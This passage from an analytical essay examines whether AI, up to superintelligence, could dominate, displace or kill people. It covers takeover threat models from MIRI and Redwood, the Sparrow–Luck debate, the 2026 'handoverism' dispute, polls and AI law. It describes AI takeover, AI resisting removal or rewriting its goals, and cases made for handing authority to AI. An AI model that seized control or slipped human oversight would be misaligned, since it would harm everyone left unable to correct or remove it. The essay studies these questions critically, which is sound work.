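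The most doubtful figure in the table is the threat removed at high capability. People who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could be the only threat to the first. If preventing that were worth 30 instead of 1, force would be worth 26 overall, even with a loss of 5 from using it. In the online discussion *But why would the AI kill us?*, one contributor asks why an AI would leave "clever antagonists" behind it. But Bales points out that to be safe from people, an AI might only need to keep a few dangerous technologies from them, much as governments already do. It could then stop them from building another AI and leave them free to do almost anything else.

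### Being left alone, neglect, displacement or extinction

People would not necessarily be safe from a superintelligence that had no use for them and no fear of them. It might deliberately leave them alone, or it might neglect them, which could be disastrous if it had been running their farms and hospitals. It might also push them off land it wanted, or kill them all.

These last two dangers have no middle range, because an AI can want what people have without wanting anything from the people. A model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and MIRI's Nate Soares, which Thorstad (2024) explains in detail in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, divides the universe into regions. An AI that doesn't care what happens in a region strips out its resources whenever that yields more than it uses up. An AI that does care still strips the region if doing so lets it gain enough elsewhere. For example, if it counted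 the worst that could happen to Earth as a loss of 5 units, it would spare Earth when it stood to gain 3 units elsewhere, but not when it stood to gain 8. A more capable AI could presumably extract more from the same land using fewer resources, so this motive would grow with capability while the motive to exploit people's labour shrank.

Thorstad finds the result plausible but unsurprising, and compares it to how he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. He objects that the model doesn't explain why an AI would care as little about people, when the AI's designers could presumably make it care a great deal. This is a fair criticism of the model as a prediction, but the model still holds as a warning because it shows that indifference would be enough for an AI to destroy people if they had something it wanted.

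MIRI expects something like this and considers human extinction the likely result. In its view, the persistence that makes an AI useful also leads it to treat people as obstacles. A system trying to push a ball up a hill has the same reason to deal with a person in its path as with a wall. This may be only a nuisance while the system is less intelligent than people, but it becomes an enormous problem once the system is smarter. MIRI adds that most goals a superintelligence might have would be very bad for people, and that not knowing which one it would have is no reason for optimism.

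Like Turner's theorem, the claim about "most goals" is weak because it doesn't show which goals an AI is likely to have. Most strings of letters are gibberish, but newspapers are full of words because nobody chooses the letters at random. MIRI therefore needs its further claim that developers using current methods are very likely to give a superintelligence the wrong goals. The danger is severe if that is right, but if developers can get the goals even roughly right, the number of terrible goals it might have had matters much less.

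The opposing case is that even a misaligned AI would probably cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them, as powerful animals often do with weaker ones. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without eating their young, apparently because they catch more rodents that way. People could do far more harm to jellyfish than they do, but swimming somewhere else is easier than exterminating them. Greater capability would make it easier for an AI to destroy people, but also easier to work with them or find its resources elsewhere.

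This is a good reason not to assume that hostility is the default, but it is much less reassuring about indifference. People have wiped out many rainforest species without being hostile to them, because they wanted the land. The number of species that people ignore also doesn't show how safe it is to be ignored, since many of those species live in places that people have no use for, and a superintelligence might find a use for nearly everything.

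Earth has only about a 330,000th of the Sun's mass, but even a tiny share of the available resources can be worth a lot to an AI that always wants more. This weakens the hope some people have that an AI that cared even slightly about humanity would spare Earth because the rest of the galaxy has so much more to offer. An AI would also start on Earth and need the planet's metal and energy to get anywhere else, so the resources closest to people might be the first it took.

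Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* takes a position between these views, that a misaligned takeover would kill a large fraction of people but probably not everyone. The notes come with a warning that they are low-effort and that the subject is very speculative. A contributor to *But why would the AI kill us?* puts the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths nearer to 50% than to 99%. These are personal judgements, and no existing data can settle the matter. People who take the threat of takeover seriously disagree about whether anyone would survive it, and any survivors could well be subjugated.

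### Potential and active domination

A superintelligence that left people alone would still have potential domination over them, just as Pettit's kindly master still dominates his slave. Potential domination therefore rises with capability almost regardless of the AI's goals. Bales mentions one exception, in which AI systems that care about people set up institutions to restrain those that don't. Active domination may peak at a lower level of capability, among systems that are strong enough to rule people but still need their labour or must guard against their resistance. If so, highly capable general systems are the most likely to give people orders, while a superintelligence is more likely to take things from people or ignore them.

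The peak might not last long. Bales suggests that an AI could disempower people while its capabilities were in the middle range and leave them alone once it no longer needed them, especially if its goals were narrow. An intelligence explosion could shorten this middle period to months. But people wouldn't automatically get back what they had lost. If the AI had taken their land and dismantled their armies, they might be free of its orders once forced labour ended but unable to support themselves.

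The middle range also exists only if the AI wants people as a means to something else. A dictator with an obedient superintelligence might want subjects who feared or admired him, and machines could not replace them. If an AI's goals were about people, such as keeping them healthy or winning their approval, it would still have a reason to control them however capable it became.

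## Whether a benevolent superintelligence would still dominate people

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that once computers were in control, people might never get it back. In the good outcome he described, the machines would be fond of people but still in control: "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets".

Some people in the technology industry are content with the idea. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, said in 2015 that people would want to be the family pet and be looked after all the time. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), an article for the news site Axios, reports that Elon Musk has predicted for more than a decade that superintelligence will make people "like pet Labradors". Musk also backs technology that would link brains to computers, so that people keep an advantage.

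A pet with a kind owner is safe, well fed and probably happy. If something is wrong with its position, the problem must be what the owner could do to it.

### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that a friendly superintelligence would be disastrous for human freedom. He starts from Pettit's view that even unused power can dominate people. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, a reply to Sparrow, breaks the argument into steps. Slightly simplified, they are:

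1. People should want to be free.
2. People are free only if nothing has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
3. A superintelligence would have that capacity even if it was friendly.
4. So people should not want even a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Researchers who worry about superintelligence mostly hope to make it care about people. Sparrow thinks people would be unfree even if those researchers succeeded completely, so he calls their work a distraction and suggests reconsidering whether to do AI research at all.

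Luck compares building a superintelligence to boarding an aeroplane. Most people will board despite the small chance of a fatal crash, because they expect to arrive safely. Nobody would board, whatever the odds, if the best possible outcome was a hijacking that ended with everyone's release after a few traumatic days. Similarly, if the best possible outcome of building a superintelligence is that it keeps people as pets, and that is bad, they can refuse to build one without estimating the chance of extinction. Luck notes that this assumes the other options are no worse.

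Sparrow takes the third step of his argument from the people he criticises. Bostrom and others believe that a superintelligence could defeat human attempts to limit its power, which is why they want it to be friendly. If they are wrong about its power, Sparrow's argument fails, but there is also much less reason for alarm about superintelligence.

A superintelligence might respect people's freedom by consulting them about what they want and then finding the best way to bring it about. Sparrow answers that a government is compatible with its citizens' freedom only if its power is "hostage to reason", meaning that it has to justify itself in terms they accept and give way if they remain unconvinced. Governments ultimately give way because citizens can overthrow them. If people could not overthrow a superintelligence, they would depend on its willingness to keep consulting them, even if it held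 a referendum on every question and obeyed every result.

Designers might instead try to guarantee that the machine would never turn against people. Sparrow argues that this guarantee would not make people free, because the machine could still harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if it were unable to turn against them, presumably because its design prevented it from wanting to. He doubts that a system with such limits on its desires would be an agent, or truly intelligent. He also doubts that people could impose these limits on a superintelligence. If they did, and the machine's fixed idea of their interests was slightly wrong, they would be unable to correct the mistake.

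Finally, Sparrow argues that people would fail Pettit's "eyeball test" with a superintelligence, because they couldn't look it in the eye without reason for fear or deference. They would work to please it, as dogs and cats please their owners, and would find it hard to make plans while wondering how it might react.

The eyeball test adds less to the argument than it seems to. Rich and poor citizens can pass it because the law protects them both, so inequality alone, of wealth or intelligence, doesn't show that people would fail it. And people who had lived for 50 years under a machine that never hurt anyone might feel at ease with it, although its power over them hadn't changed. Their feelings would then be a poor guide to whether it dominated them, and Sparrow would have to rely on what the machine could do.

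### Luck's comparison with God

Luck runs the same argument with God in place of the superintelligence. He borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's minimal idea of God as a being that can do anything, knows everything and is perfectly free. Swinburne argues that such a being must also be perfectly good.

Sparrow's points all seem to apply to God too. God's goodness doesn't remove God's power to interfere. God might consult people before sending a flood, but they could do nothing if God then ignored them. They can also hardly look God in the eye as an equal. If Sparrow is right about superintelligence, people should hope that God doesn't exist.

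The comparison with God is most effective against Sparrow's doubt that an AI with built-in limits could be an agent. A perfectly good being can't want to do wrong, yet theologians don't usually deny that God is an agent. Luck adds that most people are agents even though they couldn't form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun.

Luck is addressing people who would like God to exist, whether or not they believe God does. They have to reject at least one step of the argument. People who don't want God to exist can accept its conclusion, as the philosopher Thomas Nagel might, since he wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hoped there was no God and didn't want the universe to be like that.

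Luck's comparison also leaves out some differences between God and a superintelligence. Swinburne's God is good by definition, or nearly so, whereas a machine would be good only if its designers had succeeded, and they might never be sure that they had. Unlike God's existence, building a superintelligence is a human choice, and the few people who built one would be choosing a master for everyone else. Someone can therefore wish for a good God and consistently object to a company trying to build a benevolent superintelligence.

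The second half of Luck's paper depends less on the comparison. He rejects the first step, that people should want to be free, or at least that they should want unlimited freedom. He describes two futures in which a friendly superintelligence helps people transform themselves. These people become decadent and fearful, and decide to attack every alien civilisation that might one day threaten their comforts. In the first future, the machine can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, it can, and it stops the attack. The second future is clearly better, although the machine dominates people in it.

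Luck concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, the most they can have while something can still intervene when it would be right to. He doesn't want it to prevent every wrong. For example, it should stop a parent who burns a child with a cigarette, but not one who scolds a child slightly too harshly.

Parents are also his everyday example of acceptable domination. He cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that removing parents' unchecked power over their children would also deprive children of the intimate care they need. She thinks parents should dominate their children as little as good care allows.

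The two futures show that somebody should stop humanity from committing genocide, but not that whoever does so should be beyond anyone's control. Pettit has no objection to a police officer who stops a murder, provided the officer answers to the law. The machine in the story judges correctly, but a real one might wrongly conclude that people were planning an atrocity and lock them up to prevent it. A machine that can't act against human interests would never do that, so the choice between the two designs depends on which is more likely to do serious harm, people or the machine.

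Parenthood is a weak parallel for much the same reason. Courts, teachers and neighbours keep some watch on parents, and children eventually grow up. Luck accepts that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are, and uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible. He is also not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler, but he claims that if it were, the loss of freedom wouldn't be enough to make it bad.

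### A superintelligence that people could dismiss

Sparrow holds that citizens are free under a government because they can overthrow it. By that standard, a superintelligence that people could dismiss shouldn't dominate them.

Suppose a country puts a benevolent superintelligence in charge of its economy for five-year terms, and voters decide whether to renew each term. Their freedom depends on what would happen if they voted no. They would have to be able to manage without it, which is difficult once essential services depend on it, and it would have to be unable to stop them from removing it. They would also need to make up their minds without its help, because a machine that wrote most of what they read could win every vote without breaking any rules.

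It also matters who can switch the machine off. If only the president can, the machine may not dominate the president, but the president could use it to dominate everyone else.

The hardest case is a machine that could ignore the vote but never would. A king who commands the only army might promise to abdicate whenever parliament asks. Parliament controls him only as long as he keeps the promise, and Sparrow would presumably say the same of the machine. But a king can change his mind, and if the machine's design made it impossible for it to want to ignore the vote, it is less obvious that it would still be able to ignore it.

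"Can" may refer to what someone has the power to do or to what they could bring themselves to do. A mother who couldn't bring herself to hurt her baby still can in the first sense, because she is strong enough. Pettit's definition seems to rely on this sense, since it concerns what an agent could do if it chose to. On this reading, a superintelligence would dominate people however firmly its designers had fixed its good intentions. But the reading becomes strained if there are no circumstances in which the machine would choose to interfere. Sparrow concedes that such a machine pushes republican intuitions to their limits.

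A more useful question may be who could change the machine's goals. If its developer could retrain it, the developer has the power, and if the machine could rewrite its own goals, the machine has it. If nobody could change those goals, people wouldn't be subject to anyone's will, and it seems reasonable to say that nobody dominates them.

People under a benevolent superintelligence might still be subjugated in the wider sense. A machine with the permanent goal of keeping everyone safe might forbid mountaineering. Climbers could not challenge the rule or move somewhere it didn't apply, even though the machine wouldn't be acting on a whim.

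Designers would do better to make the machine incapable of wanting to defy a fair public vote, including a vote to dismiss it. People could then correct almost everything else about it. But such a machine would escape Sparrow's argument only in theory until someone could build one and show that they had succeeded. The design also gives up what Luck wanted, because no machine can leave every decision to people and also protect the world from their worst ones, such as a majority vote for an atrocity.

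### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the people who build AI began to argue publicly about "handoverism", the view that humanity should survive but entrust the direction of its future to AI. Successionism, a more extreme and much rarer view, holds that human extinction would be acceptable if something better took humanity's place.

In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) recalls talking to someone who builds AI at one of the big companies. He expected a (hopefully benevolent) AI to rule everyone permanently. He didn't prefer this, but saw no other option once superintelligence existed and thought it much better than everybody dying. To Teslo, the blogger Scott Alexander seems to favour a version in which people first become convinced that a godlike AI is fully aligned, then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

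Teslo objects that people would live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they no longer decided. She asks what democracy would mean there, and when most of humanity would have consented to it. EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026) also reports worries that people who had given up oversight couldn't know whether the AI would stay aligned with their interests, and that a permanent transfer of authority could prevent later generations from making their own choices.

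This is close to what Bales calls disenfranchisement, and objecting to it doesn't require accepting Pettit's theory of freedom. Someone who thinks people are free whenever nobody interferes with them could still mind having no say in how their country is run.

It is hard to know how many people in the field support handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports that Teslo estimates 30–40% of the AI safety community do, and a larger share inside the AI companies. Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before her essay appeared, so the figure is probably a rough impression. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that expecting a handover is extraordinarily common in AI safety circles, but that only some of those who expect it think it would be good.

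On 25 November, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Axios attributed this to people familiar with discussions inside the company. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

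Executives at rival companies had already spoken against handing control to AI, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, for Newsweek, that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month.

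Amodei responded to the Axios article the same day. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. In his view, society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its reporting.

He also accused Axios of confusing an AI that governs society with one that completes a particular task from beginning to end. He opposes the first, but said the second is clearly desirable in many cases and will save many lives. His examples were driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) adds that he thought it might make sense to slow or stop some uses, to limit job losses or to keep AI from developing more powerful systems by itself. He dismissed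 his rivals' talk of human control as slogans, since they were building much the same products.

Observers disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found that it matched Amodei's earlier public statements. He thought the Axios article was uncharitable, since AI systems obviously have to make some decisions. Williams is not convinced, and argues that it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. The two accounts are partly compatible, because Amodei and some of his employees could hold different views.

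Amodei's line is sensible but will be hard to apply. An AI that chooses a patient's drug is completing a task, while one that divides a health budget between cancer and dementia is governing. But a system that chose every patient's drug would in effect decide much of the budget. People could also lose control of public life without any formal transfer of power. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance or politics any more. Whether people still set the aims and could take the work back matters more than the size of each task.

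### The case for handing over decisions

The best argument for handing control to AI is that people would die if we refused. Mills attributes to Amodei and others the reasoning that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, keeping control from it becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters point to self-driving cars. Suppose that human drivers in some country kill 10,000 people a year and that self-driving cars would kill 2,000. Each year of delay to preserve human agency would then result in 8,000 more deaths.

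This is a strong case for letting machines drive, but not yet for letting them govern, because a parliament could allow driverless cars, get their full benefit in the meantime, and still ban them the next year.

The argument is harder to answer when human intervention itself causes the harm. Suppose an AI system chooses the right treatment for 950 patients out of 1,000. Doctors overrule it in 60 cases, correcting a mistake in 20 but replacing a right choice with a wrong one in the other 40. Only 930 patients now get the right treatment, so the doctors' power to intervene has harmed 20 people on balance. The hospital might do better to remove that power. But it could still review the results every year and stop using the system if they got worse, which would keep the AI under human control with little harm to patients. It would also need good evidence that the system was better than the doctors.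 Australia's aged-care assessors had reason to doubt that their own system was better than they were.

People already accept some deaths for the sake of freedom, as when doctors let a competent adult refuse a life-saving operation. But that patient risks only his own life, whereas a government that refused a superintelligence's help would risk the lives of citizens who might have wanted it. Its right to refuse for them is much less obvious, unless they had a fair chance to vote on it.

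Supporters of handover can also argue that, without it, a few people who controlled an obedient superintelligence could dominate everybody else, and people are corruptible. Luck points out that Pettit wondered in 1997 whether only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain the kind of republic he recommended, though Pettit may only have been stressing how hard that would be. Still, for someone who expects either a dictator or a benevolent machine, the machine could well be the better choice.

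Mowshowitz doesn't want a handover, but he thinks every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligence, is either worse or too unstable to last. He discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to use AI systems to monitor other AI systems and keep the aligned ones ahead of the misaligned ones. The proposal would still require a limit on the pace of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

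Mowshowitz's position is therefore close to Sparrow's, although Sparrow objects even to a superintelligence that works as intended. The man Teslo spoke to had ruled out their option. In Luck's aeroplane analogy, he was comparing a hijacking with a crash and assuming that nobody could stay at home. But Teslo told the New York Times that some people who build AI want an outside force to stop them, because they feel unable to stop on their own.

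## How experts, the public and lawmakers rank the three levels

Voters and lawmakers are the most obvious outside force that could stop AI companies. In September 2026, after a series of warnings about rogue AI agents, American pollsters surveyed thousands of people about AI. Hardly any of the pollsters asked people to compare narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence, so the results are weaker evidence of how the public ranks the three than one would think from the headlines.

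### What the polls compare

For *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll asked American adults which concerned them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming it. Of those surveyed, 52% chose the humans and 33% chose the agents. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity.

This question separates harm by people using AI from harm by AI acting alone, whatever the AI's capability. Someone thinking of police cameras or of a dictator with an obedient superintelligence would choose the first answer. The second answer covers everything from the coding agents of 2026 to a machine that rules the world. The result is good evidence that more Americans fear people with AI than fear AI acting alone, but not that they fear narrow AI more than superintelligence.

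In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. That is compatible with the 52%, because people may expect the threat to come from whoever is using the AI. "Could potentially" also covers unlikely threats, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand might reasonably be somewhat concerned. And a question about survival doesn't measure the fear that people will survive under a ruler they can't remove.

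The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that US voters, when made to choose, lean towards worrying more about economic disruption than about AI falling out of human control. This question comes closer to comparing levels, since it roughly sets general AI that replaces workers against a more powerful AI that rules people. But voters may pick the economy because they think job losses are far more likely, even if they think a loss of control would be much worse, and a single question can't separate likelihood from severity.

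Most polls don't make people rank the threats from AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports one such poll, a survey of 2,140 US adults by the polling centre AP-NORC, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes one respondent, Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota. He worried mainly that self-driving trucks would take his job, but he also brought up the film *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody".

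Democrats are much more worried than Republicans about AI in general. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. Yet similar shares of both parties told AP-NORC that the government should make human control a priority.

A few surveys have asked about superintelligence by name. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes one by Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm. The firm defined superintelligent AI to 1,000 registered US voters as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Of these voters, 58% opposed companies building such AI and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Some of the 58% may have objected to the companies more than to the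 AI, since 74% of the people in Quinnipiac's poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Aguirre runs, published a similar poll of 2,000 US adults in October 2025. In it, 64% wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proved safe and controllable. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports on support for a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill combines a pause on AI with a ban on superintelligence, so the 68% figure doesn't show which of the two voters wanted.

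Opposition to superintelligence might be specific to it or part of a more general dislike of AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. To distinguish the two, a pollster would have to describe a face-recognition network, a workforce of AI agents and a superintelligence to the same people, then ask how likely each was to leave them under someone's power and how bad that would be. Pollsters would also need to ask outside the United States, since Uyghurs, for example, would presumably answer differently from Americans.

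### Where the experts disagree

AI researchers also put human misuse near the top of their worries. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023 and asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved. 73% said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A smaller share said the same of a powerful AI with the wrong goals causing a catastrophe.

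The same survey produced a much-quoted median estimate of a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents for the chance that this would happen specifically because people couldn't control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, so the answers are probably rough impressions.

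The best-known experts disagree widely about the chance that humanity will die out after losing control of a superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues list estimates ranging from 0%, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to more than 95%, from Yudkowsky. They also sort expert opinion into three doctrines, which the table summarises.

| Doctrine | Will superintelligence soon overturn the balance of power? | Could its makers control it? | Main fear |
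|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Yes | Yes | Whoever builds it first rules everyone else |
| Extinction | Yes | No, not with the methods likely to exist in time | Humanity dies out or loses power for good |
| Replacement | No | Much less depends on the answer | Unemployment, concentrated wealth and mass manipulation |

The dominance and extinction camps agree about what a superintelligence could do but disagree about whether anyone could direct it. The replacement camp disagrees with both about how transformative AI will be. Some of its members expect AI to do nearly all human work, but they still expect separate countries and a recognisable economy, with people taking part at least as consumers and owners.

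The doctrines match the three levels only loosely. Amadori and colleagues include permanent subjugation in the extinction doctrine because they consider it about as serious and irreversible as extinction. They put mass surveillance under replacement, alongside unemployment, so no separate doctrine covers people who mainly fear a police state using narrow AI. A person can also fit more than one doctrine. Amadori and colleagues use Amodei as an example of the replacement doctrine because of an essay on the benefits of AI, but they also quote him on turning a temporary lead in AI into a lasting advantage, which belongs to dominance. He has put the chance of catastrophe, including from deliberate misuse, at 10–25%.

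Two of the four researchers work for ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence. That is a reason for some caution about their claim that virtually everyone who expects superintelligence soon thinks it can't be controlled without a breakthrough in alignment. The quotations they collect do support the broad division, however.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for the points of disagreement more systematically. They used language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had said about AI into conclusions and the premises behind them. They paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other guests, and the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. For those pairs, they used the models to identify the clashing premises and pick out the "root" clashes, which would remain even if the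 two guests settled everything else.

Claims about cause and effect made up 40% of the roots, forecasts 26%, present facts 19% and values 11%. The share for present facts was about half of what one would expect from how often the guests relied on facts.

LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what current AI can do. LeCun expects capability to rise gradually, and breakthroughs to spread so quickly that nobody keeps a decisive lead. He also expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulation by other AIs, much as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. In his view, such control would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a bug.

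LeCun and Yampolskiy therefore disagree largely about whether capability will rise slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and whether many good AIs could repair the damage from a bad one. METR's time horizons offer some evidence on the first question. They have grown very fast, which counts against LeCun's view, but fairly steadily, which he could cite in his favour. The second question is harder to test, because LeCun relies on a long history of countermeasures to new technology and Yampolskiy denies that this history applies to a failure nobody can recover from.

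The employment debate is mostly about general AI and depends even more on predictions, which made up 48% of its root disagreements. Optimists expect new jobs to replace the old ones, as they did after earlier inventions, while many pessimists think AI will be different because it can do mental work too.

Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, and the reasons they give in an interview may not be their real ones. The models' reading of the transcripts seems sound, since two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 chains of reasoning they checked. A more serious limitation for the question of subjugation is that almost everybody opposes extinction, so a debate about it leaves little room for the disagreements about values that arise over whether to hand power to a benevolent superintelligence. That dispute is more like the one about AI companions, which more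 evidence about AI would not settle. One guest, Andrew Huberman, doesn't contest the evidence that companions reduce loneliness but doubts that an artificial friend can be as good as a human one.

### Whether fear of superintelligence is a distraction

Some critics object to debating the far future because they worry that speculation about superintelligence draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. They include the editors of *Nature*, who in 2023 urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. Some critics add that this distraction suits the companies responsible for those harms.

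Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States. One group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a second read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the second, they rated how likely the harms were and how great their impact would be, and in the third they rated all three.

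The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms also rose on the same scale, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third could be due to chance. If the critics were right, it should have fallen. One result in the second experiment did favour the critics, as readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of tests, and the third and largest experiment didn't reproduce it.

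In the third experiment, people also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms were more likely, regardless of which headlines they had read.

This is fairly good evidence that reading a few headlines about superintelligence doesn't make people forget present harms, at least immediately afterwards. Years of news coverage might have a different effect. The experiments also didn't test the critics' stronger claim, which is about institutions. A person can give both dangers the highest rating, but a parliament that spends time on one has less for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

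People who try to raise public concern about AI have almost the opposite complaint. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. They found that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. Their paper came out ten months before the polls of September 2026, and the public mood may have changed since, though telling a pollster you are concerned takes much less effort than joining a campaign.

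### What the laws and promises cover

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 deals with present and future dangers in three layers. The first bans certain uses, including some kinds of social scoring, the indiscriminate collection of facial images from the internet for face-recognition databases, and most live face recognition by police in public places. The second allows high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a job or a welfare benefit, on conditions that include human oversight.

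The third layer applies to general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Developers must document how they built these models, and developers of the most capable ones must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this top group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act includes loss of control among the risks to assess. The Act has no separate category for superintelligence, so a superintelligent model would fall in the top group.

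The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. The high-risk rules are the ones that deal with present harms, and most of them were originally due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Its main reasons were that technical standards were late and that businesses needed relief, so the delay is weak evidence that superintelligence distracts lawmakers from present harms.

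The Act also has gaps where people have most to fear from narrow AI. It exempts systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. It lists reclaiming welfare benefits as a high-risk use, but its definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules set by people. A European scheme like Robodebt would therefore probably fall outside the Act, because dividing a yearly income by 26 is a rule of this kind.

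The United States has no comparable federal law. Fortune reports that Donald Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, some from leaders of AI companies, because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Amadori and colleagues warn that countries could come into conflict because they believe different doctrines. A government that expected the first superintelligence to determine who ruled the world might go to extremes to stop a rival from building it, and a rival that expected only a more productive economy would see this as unprovoked aggression.

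American and Chinese leaders have made only narrow or vague promises about human control. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and in its account of the talks China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

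Even a binding promise of human control would address only the fear of being ruled by machines. Human officials ran the surveillance platform in Xinjiang, and a human general could command obedient robot soldiers. Protecting their victims would require rules about which humans are in control and who can overrule them.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, concerns only the top level. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Such different people can sign it partly because doing so doesn't commit them to giving up narrow or general AI. The condition of public support also partly answers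 the objection that a few developers would be choosing a master for everyone else, though it would help future generations only if they could reverse the decision.

### Rules based on use, capability or autonomy

Lawmakers can regulate what people do with a system, how capable it is, or how much it does without human direction. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) sets out research priorities that more than 100 participants from 11 countries had discussed. It states that risks generally increase with autonomy, generality and skill, and that systems with all three are the hardest to control. A robotic lawnmower is highly autonomous but easy to control because it lacks the other two. The scheme comes from Aguirre's essay, so the paper isn't independent support for his view, but it shows that the idea has spread well beyond his institute.

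The table compares how the three kinds of rule would deal with five dangers.

| Danger | Rule about use | Rule about capability | Rule about autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police identify protesters by their faces | Works if courts can enforce it against the police | Misses it, because the system is narrow | Misses it, because officers make the arrests |
| An agency raises false debts automatically | Works if it covers simple software too | Misses it | Helps if staff must check each debt and can cancel it |
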